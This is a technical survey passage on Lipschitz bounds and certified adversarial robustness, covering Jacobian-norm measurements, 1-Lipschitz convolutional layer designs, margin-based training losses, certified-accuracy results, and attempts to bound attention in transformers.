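The product bound for ResNet50 was already around 10²⁷ before training. Khromov and Singh fitted trends to the bound and to the largest measured Jacobian norm from epoch 60 onwards (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Between epochs 60 and 90, the fitted bound grew about 19-fold, while the fitted norm grew by only 22%. The bound is therefore a poor guide even to how much the measured sensitivity changes during training.

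In a dense network with 256 hidden units on MNIST1D, the bound grew 66-fold over training and the measured norm 63-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the bound grew 10-fold and the measured norm 40-fold.

This growth doesn't by itself mean that the networks became less robust. The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Jacobian, and the two can grow together because cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, rewards ever larger differences between scores. However, Khromov and Singh found a similar upward trend with squared error, which gives the scores fixed targets.

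Depth had opposite effects on the measured norm before and after training. Khromov and Singh trained dense networks with one to five hidden layers of 64 units and fitted power laws to the results for two or more layers. After training, doubling the depth multiplied the product bound by about 10 and the largest measured norm by about 4. Before training, it raised the bound by about 23% but reduced the measured norm by more than 80%.

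Theorems about random networks may therefore have little bearing on trained ones. Part of the bound's increase with depth reflects a real increase in sensitivity, although the fit covers only four depths on one small dataset.

The effect of width depends on whether the network has enough parameters to fit its training data. In the CIFAR-10 table, the measured norm rises from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then falls to 106 at width 40. The parameter count reaches 50,000, the number of training images, between widths 11 and 12. Near this point, a network can only just fit the data and tends to need steep changes between examples, whereas a wider network can fit the same data more smoothly. Test error followed the same pattern, known as double descent. The product bound also rose and fell in the convolutional networks, but in dense networks on MNIST1D it started to rise again at large widths.

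Adam led to much larger measured norms than plain stochastic gradient descent, while dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) reduced them. Khromov and Singh also added the largest Jacobian norm to the training loss as a penalty. This improved the test loss but barely changed the product bound, so a network can improve without a meaningful change in the bound.

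### Vision transformers

Khromov and Singh also measured a vision transformer with 12 layers and 6 heads per layer, using 50,000 ImageNet images and a single training run. They report only Jacobian norms for it because standard attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For smaller vision transformers on CIFAR-10, the norms again rose and then fell as the width increased.

The large transformer does have an upper bound, because its LayerNorm limits the size of the tokens that reach each attention layer, but the rules from the earlier sections make that bound enormous. Suppose that every weight matrix has norm 1, so none of them magnifies its input, and that each layer has a single head and LayerNorm has unit scale and an ε of 0.00001. With tokens of 384 numbers, the attention bound is 1 + 2 × 384 = 769, measured by the largest change in any token. Multiplying by LayerNorm's worst-case gain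 of 316 and adding 1 for the residual connection gives about 243,000 per attention sub-block. A dense sub-block with GELU contributes about 358. Over 12 layers, the product is around 10⁹⁵.

### CLEVER and the limits of sampling

Sampling can noticeably underestimate a network's largest Jacobian norm, even with many images. For ResNet-18, the largest norm over the whole ImageNet training set was about 279, while the largest in random subsets of 50,000 images was 221 on average. A certificate based on 221 would have a radius 26% larger than one based on 279, and 279 is itself only a lower estimate of the true maximum.

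Weng and colleagues designed the CLEVER score to correct for what sampling misses. For each rival class, it works as follows:

1. Draw batches of random points in a ball around the input, and compute the gradient norm of the difference between the two scores at each point.
2. Keep the largest norm from each batch.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima. This distribution has a finite upper end, and extreme value theory shows that the maxima of large samples often follow it when the sampled quantity is bounded.
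4. Take the fitted upper end as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the margin by it.

The score is the smallest result over all the rival classes, capped at the radius of the ball. It estimates how far the input can move without changing the predicted class, and it can be computed for networks far too large for exact algorithms.

The fit can't correct for gradient masking, the flattening of gradients in Goodfellow's counterexample. Suppose a function on an interval of length 1 has a slope of 1 everywhere except on a ramp 0.0001 wide, where its slope is 1,000. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 random points all miss the ramp. In that case, every sampled gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1,000 times too low.

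Weng and colleagues responded by extending CLEVER to networks that begin with a non-differentiable step, such as rounding. The extension replaces that step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. This handles Goodfellow's rounding example. The result is still an estimate, so it can't certify a prediction, though it can help to compare networks.

### What an adversarial example proves

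An adversarial example gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues plot the margin of an ordinary ResNet-56 classifier around one CIFAR-10 image. The margin is 10.2 at the image and falls to 0 within a distance of about 0.07, so its average slope is about 10.2/0.07, or 146. Since the margin can change at most √2 times as fast as the score vector, the Lipschitz constant of the scores is at least 146/√2, or about 103.

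No algorithm can certify a radius above 0.07 for this image, because the prediction changes at that distance. Changing 318 of the image's 3,072 colour values by one level out of 256 produces a perturbation of this size. The network is therefore very sensitive, although the product bound may still greatly overstate its sensitivity.

For comparison, Brau and colleagues plot a 1-Lipschitz network around a CIFAR-10 image. Its certified radius is about 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. The ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin 30 times larger, but its prediction changes at less than a third of that radius. The plots don't show how typical these values are. But a tighter bound could not certify a radius of 0.24 for the ResNet-56 at this image, so reaching that radius would require a different network.

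## How tight can the bound be made when a convolutional network is designed for it?

A 1-Lipschitz network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 whatever its parameters, so nobody has to estimate a bound after training. The certified radius is the margin divided by √2, and what remains is to train the network to produce large margins. Most published results use a Euclidean radius of 36/255, or about 0.141, which requires a margin of about 0.2. Within this radius, an attacker can change one colour value by 36 levels out of 256, or 1,296 values by one level each. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and an ImageNet photograph usually has 150,528, so the same radius is a much smaller change relative to the image on ImageNet.

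If each layer has a bound of 1, the product bound is 1 at any depth, and it is tight when the layers preserve lengths. Designers can keep the weights within this limit by penalizing weights that break it, computing the weights with a formula that always satisfies it, or restricting the optimizer to weights that satisfy it.

### Penalizing the weights

Cisse and colleagues took the first approach in 2017 with Parseval networks. They add the penalty (β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training loss, using the Frobenius norm. The penalty is zero only when the columns of W are perpendicular and have length 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step on this penalty, with β and the learning rate both set to ½, is also a step of a classical algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. Each step changes every singular value σ of W to σ(3 − σ²)/2. Over four steps, a singular value of 0.5 becomes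 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and then 0.999.

However, training takes only a few such steps per update, and the classification loss moves the weights away again, so the norms end up close to 1 but can exceed it. If 20 layers each have a norm of 1.02, their product is 1.49, and the margin has to be divided by that product for the certificate to be valid. LiResNet, a residual convolutional network from 2023, also relies on a penalty. Training estimates each block's bound by power iteration and includes the product of these bounds in the loss.

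### Formulas that guarantee the limit

In a reparameterized layer, the optimizer updates an unconstrained matrix θ, and a fixed formula turns θ into the weight matrix W. Spectral normalization uses W = θ/‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the largest singular value of θ. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has singular values of 6.708 and 2.236, which normalization reduces to 1 and 0.33. The layer then meets the Lipschitz limit of 1, but it shrinks one direction to a third of its length, and a stack of such layers can lose much of the signal.

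Prach and Lampert's almost-orthogonal layer (AOL), from 2022, rescales θ without computing singular values. It adds up the absolute values in each row of θᵀθ and divides the matching column of θ by the square root of that sum. In the example, θᵀθ has rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). Both rows sum to 45, and √45 is 6.708, so the result is the same as before.

To see why AOL always works, let D be the diagonal matrix of these sums, and let W = θD^(−1/2) be the rescaled matrix. In each row of D − θᵀθ, the diagonal entry equals the sum of the absolute values of the others. A symmetric matrix with this property has no negative eigenvalues. Multiplying D − θᵀθ by D^(−1/2) on both sides gives I − WᵀW, which therefore has no negative eigenvalues either, so the norm of W is at most 1.

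The Cayley transform produces an exactly orthogonal matrix, which preserves every length. Trockman and Kolter applied it to convolutional layers in 2021. For a 2 × 2 matrix, it works as follows:

1. Take any matrix θ, for example with rows (2, 1) and (1.5, 7).
2. Subtract its transpose to get A = θ − θᵀ, with rows (0, −0.5) and (0.5, 0). This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that its transpose is −A.
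3. Compute W = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Here I − A has rows (1, 0.5) and (−0.5, 1), and (I + A)⁻¹ is the same matrix divided by 1.25. Their product W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6).

W rotates every vector by about 53 degrees. For example, it turns (1, 1) into (1.4, −0.2), which also has length √2. The method works at any size because (I − A)ᵀ = I + A and these two matrices give the same product in either order. It follows that

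WᵀW = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I.

Luo and colleagues note that the Cayley transform can't produce orthogonal matrices with an eigenvalue of −1. In two dimensions, this excludes the 180-degree rotation and all reflections.

Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC), which Singla and Feizi introduced in 2021, instead uses the matrix exponential of A, which is the infinite series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. In the example, this gives a rotation by 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. A computer has to cut the series short, and stopping after A²/2 gives a matrix that stretches every vector by a factor of 1.008. SOC keeps more terms, so its error is smaller, but its layers can still slightly exceed the limit.

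*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the series by using reflections. Its block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layer computes W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ from an unconstrained matrix V with fewer columns than rows. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6). The rotation in the Cayley example requires two BRO layers in a row.

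For convolutional layers, the Cayley and BRO formulas apply to each of the small matrices that the Fourier transform produces. SOC instead applies a convolution several times to every input, which slows inference. In a ten-layer network that Lai and colleagues tested on CIFAR-100, inference took almost six times as long with SOC as with BRO.

### Residual layers with a constant of 1

In the convex potential layer (CPL), the branch opposes its input, so the eigenvalues of the block's Jacobian stay between −1 and 1. The SDP-based Lipschitz layer (SLL), which Araujo and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines this idea with AOL. In its simplest form, it computes

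x − 2θD⁻¹ ReLU(θᵀx + b),

where D is again the diagonal matrix of row sums. Its Jacobian is I − 2θD⁻¹Sθᵀ, where the diagonal matrix S marks the units that are on. The matrix θD⁻¹Sθᵀ is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. Turning on all the units can only increase its eigenvalues, and it then equals θD^(−1/2) times its own transpose. By the AOL argument, the largest eigenvalue is at most 1. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between −1 and 1, and because it is symmetric, its norm is at most 1.

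With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, the layer computes x − 2 ReLU(x), which equals −|x|. An ordinary chain of ReLU layers can't compute this function with a product bound of 1.

CPL divides the whole branch by ‖θ‖², whereas SLL scales each unit separately. If θ = diag(10, 1), CPL changes the second coordinate's slope only from 1 to 0.98 when the second unit turns on, so the layer is almost linear in that coordinate. SLL changes the slope from 1 to −1 in each coordinate when its unit turns on.

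### Optimizing over orthogonal matrices

Training a reparameterized layer requires repeatedly computing its formula and differentiating through it. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, avoid this by training the orthogonal matrix itself. An ordinary gradient step would destroy the matrix's orthogonality, so they turn the gradient into a small skew-symmetric matrix A and multiply the weight matrix by exp(A). Because A is skew-symmetric, exp(A) is orthogonal, and so is its product with the weight matrix.

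Each step is small, so they can replace the exponential with I + A + A²/2 whenever the Frobenius norm of A is below 0.05. One such update raises the weight matrix's norm by at most about 0.0000002. At the end of every epoch, they reset all the singular values to 1 to remove the accumulated error.

This method works for square matrices but not for convolution kernels, so LipNeXt contains no convolutions. Instead, each block shifts a sixteenth of its channels one pixel to the left, and equal shares to the right, up and down. The edges wrap around, so the shifts only reorder the values and preserve vector lengths. Orthogonal matrices mix the channels at each position, and the activation function takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels. Without the shifts, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 53.6%.

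Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with circular padding preserves all lengths only if its kernel has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. This isn't true for very small images. On a loop of three pixels, for example, the kernel (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) also preserves lengths. The theorem holds for a 3 × 3 kernel when the image is at least five pixels wide and high, which covers most practical cases.

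LipNeXt also trains with 16-bit numbers to save time. Brau and colleagues point out that whether its bound holds therefore depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline. Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) gives counterexamples in which rounding inside the network invalidates a certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic.

### Training for large margins

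A Lipschitz bound of 1 certifies almost no radius if the margins are close to zero. The standard remedy is to subtract an offset m from the correct class's score during training. With m = √2 · L · ε, the correct class still has the highest score only if its margin is large enough to certify the desired radius ε. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, m is about 0.2. If the correct class scores 1.0 and its rival 0.9, the training loss uses 0.8 and 0.9, so it penalizes the prediction as if it were wrong. Tsuzuku and colleagues instead add m to every wrong score, which is equivalent because the softmax depends only on differences between scores.

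A second setting, the temperature t, controls how strongly the loss continues to favour larger margins once an example has reached the target. The training procedure divides the scores by t before the softmax and multiplies the loss by t. With two classes and a margin M, raising the margin slightly reduces the loss at a rate of 1/(1 + e^((M − m)/t)). For m = 0.2, the rates are:

| Margin | Rate at t = 0.1 | Rate at t = 1 |
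|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.43 |

Training at the low temperature concentrates on the example that misses the target, while training at the high temperature gives almost as much weight to the one that has already passed. This is consistent with Brau and colleagues' report that a higher temperature improves certified accuracy at large radii but reduces ordinary accuracy.

GloRo networks build the target into their extra output, the abstention class. At radius ε, its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 · L · ε, and training uses ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes. Suppose L = 1 and the top two scores are 0.9 and 0.6. At a radius of 36/255, the abstention class scores about 0.8, so the network certifies its prediction. At 72/255, the abstention class scores about 1.0, which is the highest score, so the network does not certify the prediction. EMMA, the loss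 that LiResNet and LipNeXt use, instead adjusts the scores of the wrong classes separately for each example.

Lai and colleagues multiply the cross-entropy loss by (1 − p)⁵, where p is the probability of the correct class after the offset. This factor is 0.59 at p = 0.1 but 0.03 at p = 0.5, so examples with large margins soon stop influencing training. Replacing cross-entropy with this loss in a ten-layer BRO network on CIFAR-10 raised certified accuracy from 62.1% to 63.4% at 36/255 and from 29.2% to 32.6% at 108/255. Clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, fell from 77.5% to 76.9%.

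### Certified accuracy so far

The following table shows results at a Euclidean radius of 36/255. Some networks were trained with extra images generated by a diffusion model. The BRONet and LipNeXt results come from the papers that introduced them. Lai and colleagues took the Cayley and SLL results from the literature and retrained LiResNet without generated images.

| Dataset | Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
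|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley (2021) | 21 million | no | 74.6% | 61.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | SLL (2023) | 236 million | no | 73.3% | 64.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | LiResNet (2024 version) | 83 million | no | 81.0% | 69.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet (2025) | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% |
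| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt (2026) | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | LiResNet (2024 version) | 98 million | no | 47.3% | 35.3% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| ImageNet | BRONet (2025) | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt (2026) | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% |

Much of LipNeXt's lead comes from its size. A version with 64 million parameters reached 71.2% on CIFAR-10 without generated images, only 0.6 points above BRONet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but certifies only 0.5 points more than BRONet does with generated images. Its main advantage is that large versions can be trained in a reasonable time. With a billion parameters, it took 8.9 minutes per epoch on ImageNet, while BRONet took 10.5 minutes with 86 million.

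The ranking also depends on the radius. At 108/255, an AOL network from 2022 still had the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (49.0%) among networks trained without generated images, although its clean accuracy was only 71.6%. Increasing LipNeXt's parameters from 64 to 256 million lowered its certified accuracy at this radius from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such declines to overfitting on a small dataset.

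### The remaining gap to attacks

Lai and colleagues also attacked a 37-million-parameter BRONet with AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. Its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.1%. The certificates and the attacks use the same network and the same Euclidean radii:

| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
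| 72/255 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108/255 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

The true robust accuracy lies between the two figures. At 36/255, only 6.2% of the test images are undecided. The rest are either certified as robust, or the network misclassifies them, either without an attack or under one. The undecided share grows with the radius. It could shrink if a tighter bound certified more images or a better attack found more adversarial examples.

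The accuracy under attack at 72/255 is almost the same as the certified accuracy at 36/255, so at this accuracy the radius the network can withstand is at most about twice the certified radius. For an ordinary ResNet50, by comparison, the product bound exceeds the measured sensitivity by about 40 orders of magnitude.

These Euclidean results aren't comparable with results that limit the change in each pixel value. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by just 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 111/255.

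### The cost in accuracy and the need for data

Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lai and colleagues trained an ordinary network under the same conditions, so their results don't isolate how much designing for the bound lowers clean accuracy. On ImageNet the drop appears large. An ordinary ResNet50 classifies about three quarters of the test images correctly, while the 2-billion-parameter LipNeXt classifies 57.0% correctly. Accuracy fell further when Hu and colleagues trained a second network of the same size for a radius of 1, about seven times the first network's. Its clean accuracy was 41.0%, and its certified accuracy at that radius was 22.4%.

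*LiST* (2026) argues that a rigid Lipschitz constraint often prevents a network from producing the large margins that certification needs. Lai and colleagues support a similar view with a theorem that limits how far the margin-based training loss can fall below the error rate on new data when the Lipschitz constant is small. The theorem doesn't show that either the loss or the error rate has to be high. Their experiments give more direct evidence, because none of the training examples they plotted had a margin above 2, even when they increased the reward for large margins.

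In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) found in experiments on CIFAR-10 that doubling the training set raised certified accuracy at 36/255 by about five percentage points. They trained for more epochs on the smaller sets, so the larger sets didn't benefit from extra computation. They also found that a convolutional design helps robust classification much less than it helps ordinary classification.

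The gains can't continue at that rate, because accuracy can't exceed 100%. Prach and Lampert describe an S-shaped curve, which flattens in their MNIST results. Generated images also seem to add less than five points per doubling. When Lai and colleagues added 4 million of them to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, which is more than six doublings, BRONet's certified accuracy rose by 7.7 points. The shortfall may come partly from the flattening curve and partly from generated images being less informative than new photographs.

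## Can a network with attention be given a useful guarantee?

Multiplying layer bounds gives a 12-layer vision transformer a bound of around 10⁹⁵, even if none of its weight matrices magnifies its input. With a bound that large, the radius is too small to be useful at any realistic margin. Researchers have tried to get better guarantees by changing how attention computes its weights, by limiting the weight matrices during training, and by adding noise to the input and taking a majority vote.

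### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues, who proved that standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, also designed a replacement that has one. Their L2 attention scores two tokens by the squared distance between the query of one and the key of the other:

sᵢⱼ = −‖Qxᵢ − Kxⱼ‖² / √k.

The softmax turns these scores into weights as before. To guarantee a finite Lipschitz constant, the layer uses the same matrix for queries and keys (Q = K). The proof also requires the layer to multiply each weighted average by QᵀQ/√k before applying V. Kim and colleagues expect this multiplication to do little harm, since V can compensate.

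When Q = K, a token's query equals its own key, so its score with itself is 0, the highest possible. Another token at distance t has a score of −t² (taking k = 1), so its attention weight is at most e^(−t²). Standard attention is so sensitive because the variance of the tokens under the attention weights can grow without limit. Here, a distant token adds little to that variance, because its weight shrinks much faster than its squared distance grows.

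The earlier example had three tokens at 0, t and −t, with Q = K = V = 1. With standard attention, the derivative of the first output with respect to the first token is 67 at t = 10 and grows without limit as t increases. With L2 attention, it is at most about 1.65 for any t.

Different query and key matrices can undo this. Suppose Q = 1 and K = −1. A token at 10 has a query of 10 and a key of −10, while tokens at −5 and −15 have keys of 5 and 15. Those two keys are equally close to the query, so the two tokens share nearly all its attention. The variance of their positions is 25, and it grows without limit as all three positions are scaled up.

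Even with Q = K, many distant tokens can together attract a good deal of attention, so the bound still grows with the number of tokens n. The weighted average of the squared distances is largest when all the other tokens are equally far away. Its maximum, c, satisfies c · e^(c+1) = n − 1. For a single head with k = 1 and weights of 1, the Euclidean bound is

√n (4c + 1).

The value of c is 2.6 for 100 tokens and 6.4 for 10,000, so the bounds are about 115 and 2,640. In the ℓ∞ norm the factor √n disappears, which leaves bounds of 11.5 and 26.4. None of these numbers depends on the token radius R. For standard attention with 100 tokens, the published √n bound is 140 at R = 2 and about 347,000 at R = 100.

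The published Euclidean formula for several heads mistakenly uses the norm of Q instead of its square. With a single token, Q = 2 and the other weights equal to 1, the layer multiplies its input by 4, but the formula gives 2. The formula remains valid when the norm of Q is at most 1.

L2 attention removes the bound's dependence on R, but the bound still grows with depth. Twelve such layers with 100 tokens and ordinary residual connections have a product bound of about 6 × 10²⁴, excluding the dense layers. Kim and colleagues used their bound to build an invertible attention layer for a character-level language model. Invertibility requires a finite Lipschitz constant but no certified radius.

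### Cosine attention and centred tokens

*LipsFormer* (2023), by Qi, Wang and colleagues, replaces more of the transformer. Its attention layer divides queries, keys and values by their lengths, so each score depends only on the angle between a query and a key, and then scales the scores by a fixed number. CenterNorm, its replacement for LayerNorm, subtracts the mean of a token's entries but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean never lengthens a vector, so only CenterNorm's trained scale can magnify a change. LipsFormer also gives each residual branch an adjustable weight and starts training with weight matrices of norm 1.

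However, dividing a query by its length magnifies changes to short queries, much as LayerNorm does with small tokens. The gain can reach 1,000 when ε, the small constant in the division, is 10⁻⁶. With that ε, a size parameter of 128, a score scale of 12 and weight norms of 1, the LipsFormer theorem gives a bound of about 390 million for one attention layer. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the official code sets ε to 0, which may leave no finite bound.

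LipsFormer was designed to make vision transformers train stably without aids such as gradually raising the learning rate at the start. The paper argues that Lipschitz continuity matters more for stability than such tricks. LipsFormer controls the weight norms only at the start of training, so the final bound can be much larger than the initial one. When Newhouse and colleagues trained their own version of LipsFormer on internet text, its bound was about 2 × 10¹²⁹.

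### Limiting the weights of a language model

Newhouse and colleagues enforced limits on the weights throughout training. They took the 1/d attention scaling and weighted residual averages from Large and colleagues, omitted layer normalization, and kept the root mean square (RMS) of each initial token vector at or below 1. For their bounds, they measured the size of a change as the largest RMS change in any token.

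After every training step, they brought each weight matrix back within a chosen limit. Spectral normalization, one way to do this, also shrinks directions that were already within the limit. Their alternative, the spectral soft cap, shrinks mainly the large singular values. It first replaces each singular value x with x − αx³, then applies x + αx³ to the result. With α = 0.1, a singular value of 1 becomes 0.973, while a value of 0.1 hardly changes.

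The choice of optimizer also mattered. In tests on small dense networks and transformers, Muon, a recent optimizer, gave lower losses than the more common AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. Muon's updates have a spectral norm of at most the learning rate η. If weight decay multiplies the weights by 1 − λη at each step, it reduces a matrix's spectral norm w by λη · w, and the update adds at most η, so the norm can't grow beyond 1/λ. AdamW's updates have no such limit.

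The main experiment used transformers with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of tokens in unseen internet text that the model predicted correctly from the preceding text. The last column gives the largest number that appeared inside the network on a batch of test text.

| Model | Limit on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 1 | 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
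| Constrained, soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| Constrained | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| LipsFormer | none after the start | 10¹³⁰ | 30.1% | 61 |
| Ordinary baseline | none | none | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a limit of 16 matched the baseline only after training on four times as much text. When Newhouse and colleagues removed the weight limits but kept the other changes, training failed. The limits therefore seem to serve the same purpose as normalization in an ordinary transformer.

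Most of the bound of 10 comes from a factor of 8 that scales the final scores. This factor doesn't affect the certified radius, because it scales the margins by the same amount. A strict certificate would also need proven upper bounds on the trained weight norms. Newhouse and colleagues ran only two rounds of power iteration in spectral normalization, and the norms exceeded their limits by around 10%.

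Even a bound of 10 guarantees little about text. Suppose each token is a vector of 768 numbers, as in the smallest GPT-2, and the model scores a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. An RMS bound of 10 then corresponds to a Euclidean bound of about 81 on the scores at one position. With a margin of 10, the prediction is safe as long as no token vector moves by more than 0.087. But the vectors can have length 27.7, and two perpendicular vectors of that length are 39 apart. The certificate therefore covers only tiny changes to the vectors, which nobody can make by typing, and is far too small to cover replacing a word.

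A small Lipschitz bound reduced performance less on an easier task. A transformer with 2 million parameters and a bound below 2 correctly predicted 60% of the characters in unseen Shakespeare text. Its validation loss was 1.29, compared with 1.47 for a larger published baseline, although Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not be carefully tuned.

### What small activations reveal

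In the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴, no activation exceeded 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case and that the bound may be loose. With weight norms of 16, their calculation allows a token's RMS to exceed 10²⁰ by the last layer, and it uses these RMS limits as radii in the attention bounds.

Smaller radii would greatly lower the bound, but it would still be far too large to be useful. If every query, key and value had an RMS of at most 160, the same calculation would give about 10⁷⁸ before the output layer. Even that figure would not be a certificate, because running the network on ordinary text doesn't establish how large the activations can become on the worst input.

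The size of a function's output also doesn't limit its slope. For example, sin(1000x) never exceeds 1 but has a slope of 1,000 at zero. To find how sensitive the model is near real text, one would have to measure its Jacobian or attack it.

### Certified vision transformers

For images, an attacker really can make small changes to the input, so a Euclidean guarantee is more meaningful. Gupta and Verma (2023), in *CertViT*, start from a trained vision transformer and lower its Lipschitz bound in four steps:

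1. Replace standard attention with L2 attention and retrain the new layers.
2. Move every weight towards zero by a fixed amount, setting the smallest weights to exactly zero.
3. Adjust each layer so that its outputs stay close to the original ones on the training data, and alternate this with step 2.
4. Train the whole network further to recover lost accuracy.

The weight-shrinking method was also applied to convolutional networks, which allows a comparison. The radius is 1.58 for MNIST and 36/255 for the other datasets. TinyImageNet has smaller images than ImageNet. Accuracy under attack is measured against PGD, a standard gradient-based attack.

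| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | convolutional | 98.2% | 82.9% | 61.3% |
| MNIST | transformer | 97.8% | 64.2% | 54.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | convolutional | 81.2% | 69.8% | 69.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | transformer | 75.1% | 42.7% | 33.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | convolutional | 42.4% | 35.2% | 25.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | transformer | 46.2% | 21.6% | 9.1% |
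| TinyImageNet | convolutional | 38.1% | 34.9% | 26.3% |
| TinyImageNet | transformer | 36.3% | 13.1% | 2.3% |

Gupta and Verma tested 14 transformers on ImageNet, and only the two smallest had a certified accuracy above zero. ViT-T/16 reached 21.7% with a bound of 10.9, and DeiT-T reached 17.3% with a bound of 13.6. The next smallest bound was 72.9, which requires a margin of about 14.6 to certify a radius of 36/255. ViT-L/16 had a bound of 1.7 × 10⁹ and a certified accuracy of zero, although it classified 74.8% of 1,000 sampled images correctly under attack.

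The smallest bounds need checking before anyone relies on them. Gupta and Verma describe how they compute the bound for dense, convolutional and attention layers and GELU, but not for layer normalization. Standard vision transformers use layer normalization, which can magnify small changes several hundredfold. If the reported bounds leave it out, the certificates aren't valid.

The figure of 10.9 is also surprisingly low for a network with 24 residual connections, since it works out to an average factor of only 1.10 per connection. Unless the first or last layers shrink changes considerably, the branches can then have an average bound of only about 0.1. Yet clean accuracy fell by less than five percentage points when the method lowered the total from about 2 × 10²⁷ to 10.9. It's also odd that the method certified far more images on ImageNet than on TinyImageNet, though pre-training may explain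 part of the difference.

*LipShiFT* (Menon, Franco and Günnemann, 2025) avoids the attention problem by adapting ShiftViT, a network with the general layout of a vision transformer that shifts channels between neighbouring positions instead of using attention. Shifts that only reorder values have a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is also why LipNeXt uses them. The paper found that training for large margins acts as a strong regularizer while restricting the weights in successive layers. But a certificate for such a network is not evidence that attention can be certified.

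*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) keeps a form of attention and targets language tasks. It makes all the linear operations in the attention layer orthogonal and bounds the rest of the layer by combining the Lipschitz constants of the individual softmax elements. The paper reports better deterministic certificates than earlier methods for transformers. Language certificates are hard to compare with image certificates because the same distance means something different for word vectors than for pixels.

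### What a constrained transformer can represent

A limit on the Lipschitz constant could also rule out functions that the task requires, as it does for ReLU networks with a tight product bound. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study this question for an attention layer that computes

x − η Σⱼ Pⱼ A yⱼ.

Here x is the token being updated, the yⱼ are the tokens it attends to (its context), and the weights Pⱼ are the softmax of the scores xᵀAyⱼ. The same matrix A determines both the scores and the values.

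The design works much like the convex potential layer. When x changes and the context stays fixed, the Jacobian is I − ηC, where C is the covariance of the vectors Ayⱼ under the attention weights. The eigenvalues of C lie between 0 and M², where M is the length of the longest Ayⱼ. If η is at most 2/M², the Jacobian's eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1, so the layer can't magnify a change in x. This limit on η offsets the variance that makes standard attention unstable. The limit depends on the size of the tokens, so each layer needs its own.

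The rest of the network consists of dense layers of the convex potential type. Furuya and colleagues prove that, on a closed and bounded set, such transformers can approximate any single-output function that is 1-Lipschitz in x and has a chosen finite Lipschitz constant in the context. They treat the context as a distribution, so the result holds for any number of tokens.

The constant of 1 applies only when the context stays fixed, but changing an image usually changes both x and its context. Suppose a single token x lies between −1 and 1, with A = −1 and η = 2. If the context is a separate token y, the output is x + 2y, which is 1-Lipschitz in x. In self-attention the token is its own context, so the output is 3x and the constant is 3. Furuya and colleagues prove that the constant with respect to the context is finite, but it depends on the input region and the number of layers, so the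 result doesn't give a small bound for certifying images.

Their theorem also allows arbitrary linear layers at the start and end of the network. It shows that some weights satisfy the Lipschitz limits and approximate the target, but it doesn't give a formula that keeps every choice of weights within the limits during training. Furuya and colleagues mention an anonymous 2026 paper that builds a 1-Lipschitz self-attention layer by a related method, also based on convex functions.

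### Smoothing the output with noise

Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's classifications of copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. It needs no Lipschitz bound on the network and works with any base classifier, as Brau and colleagues note. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each input value, and let p be the probability that the network classifies the noisy input as "cat". As the input moves, p can't change arbitrarily fast, even if the network's output jumps from one class to another.

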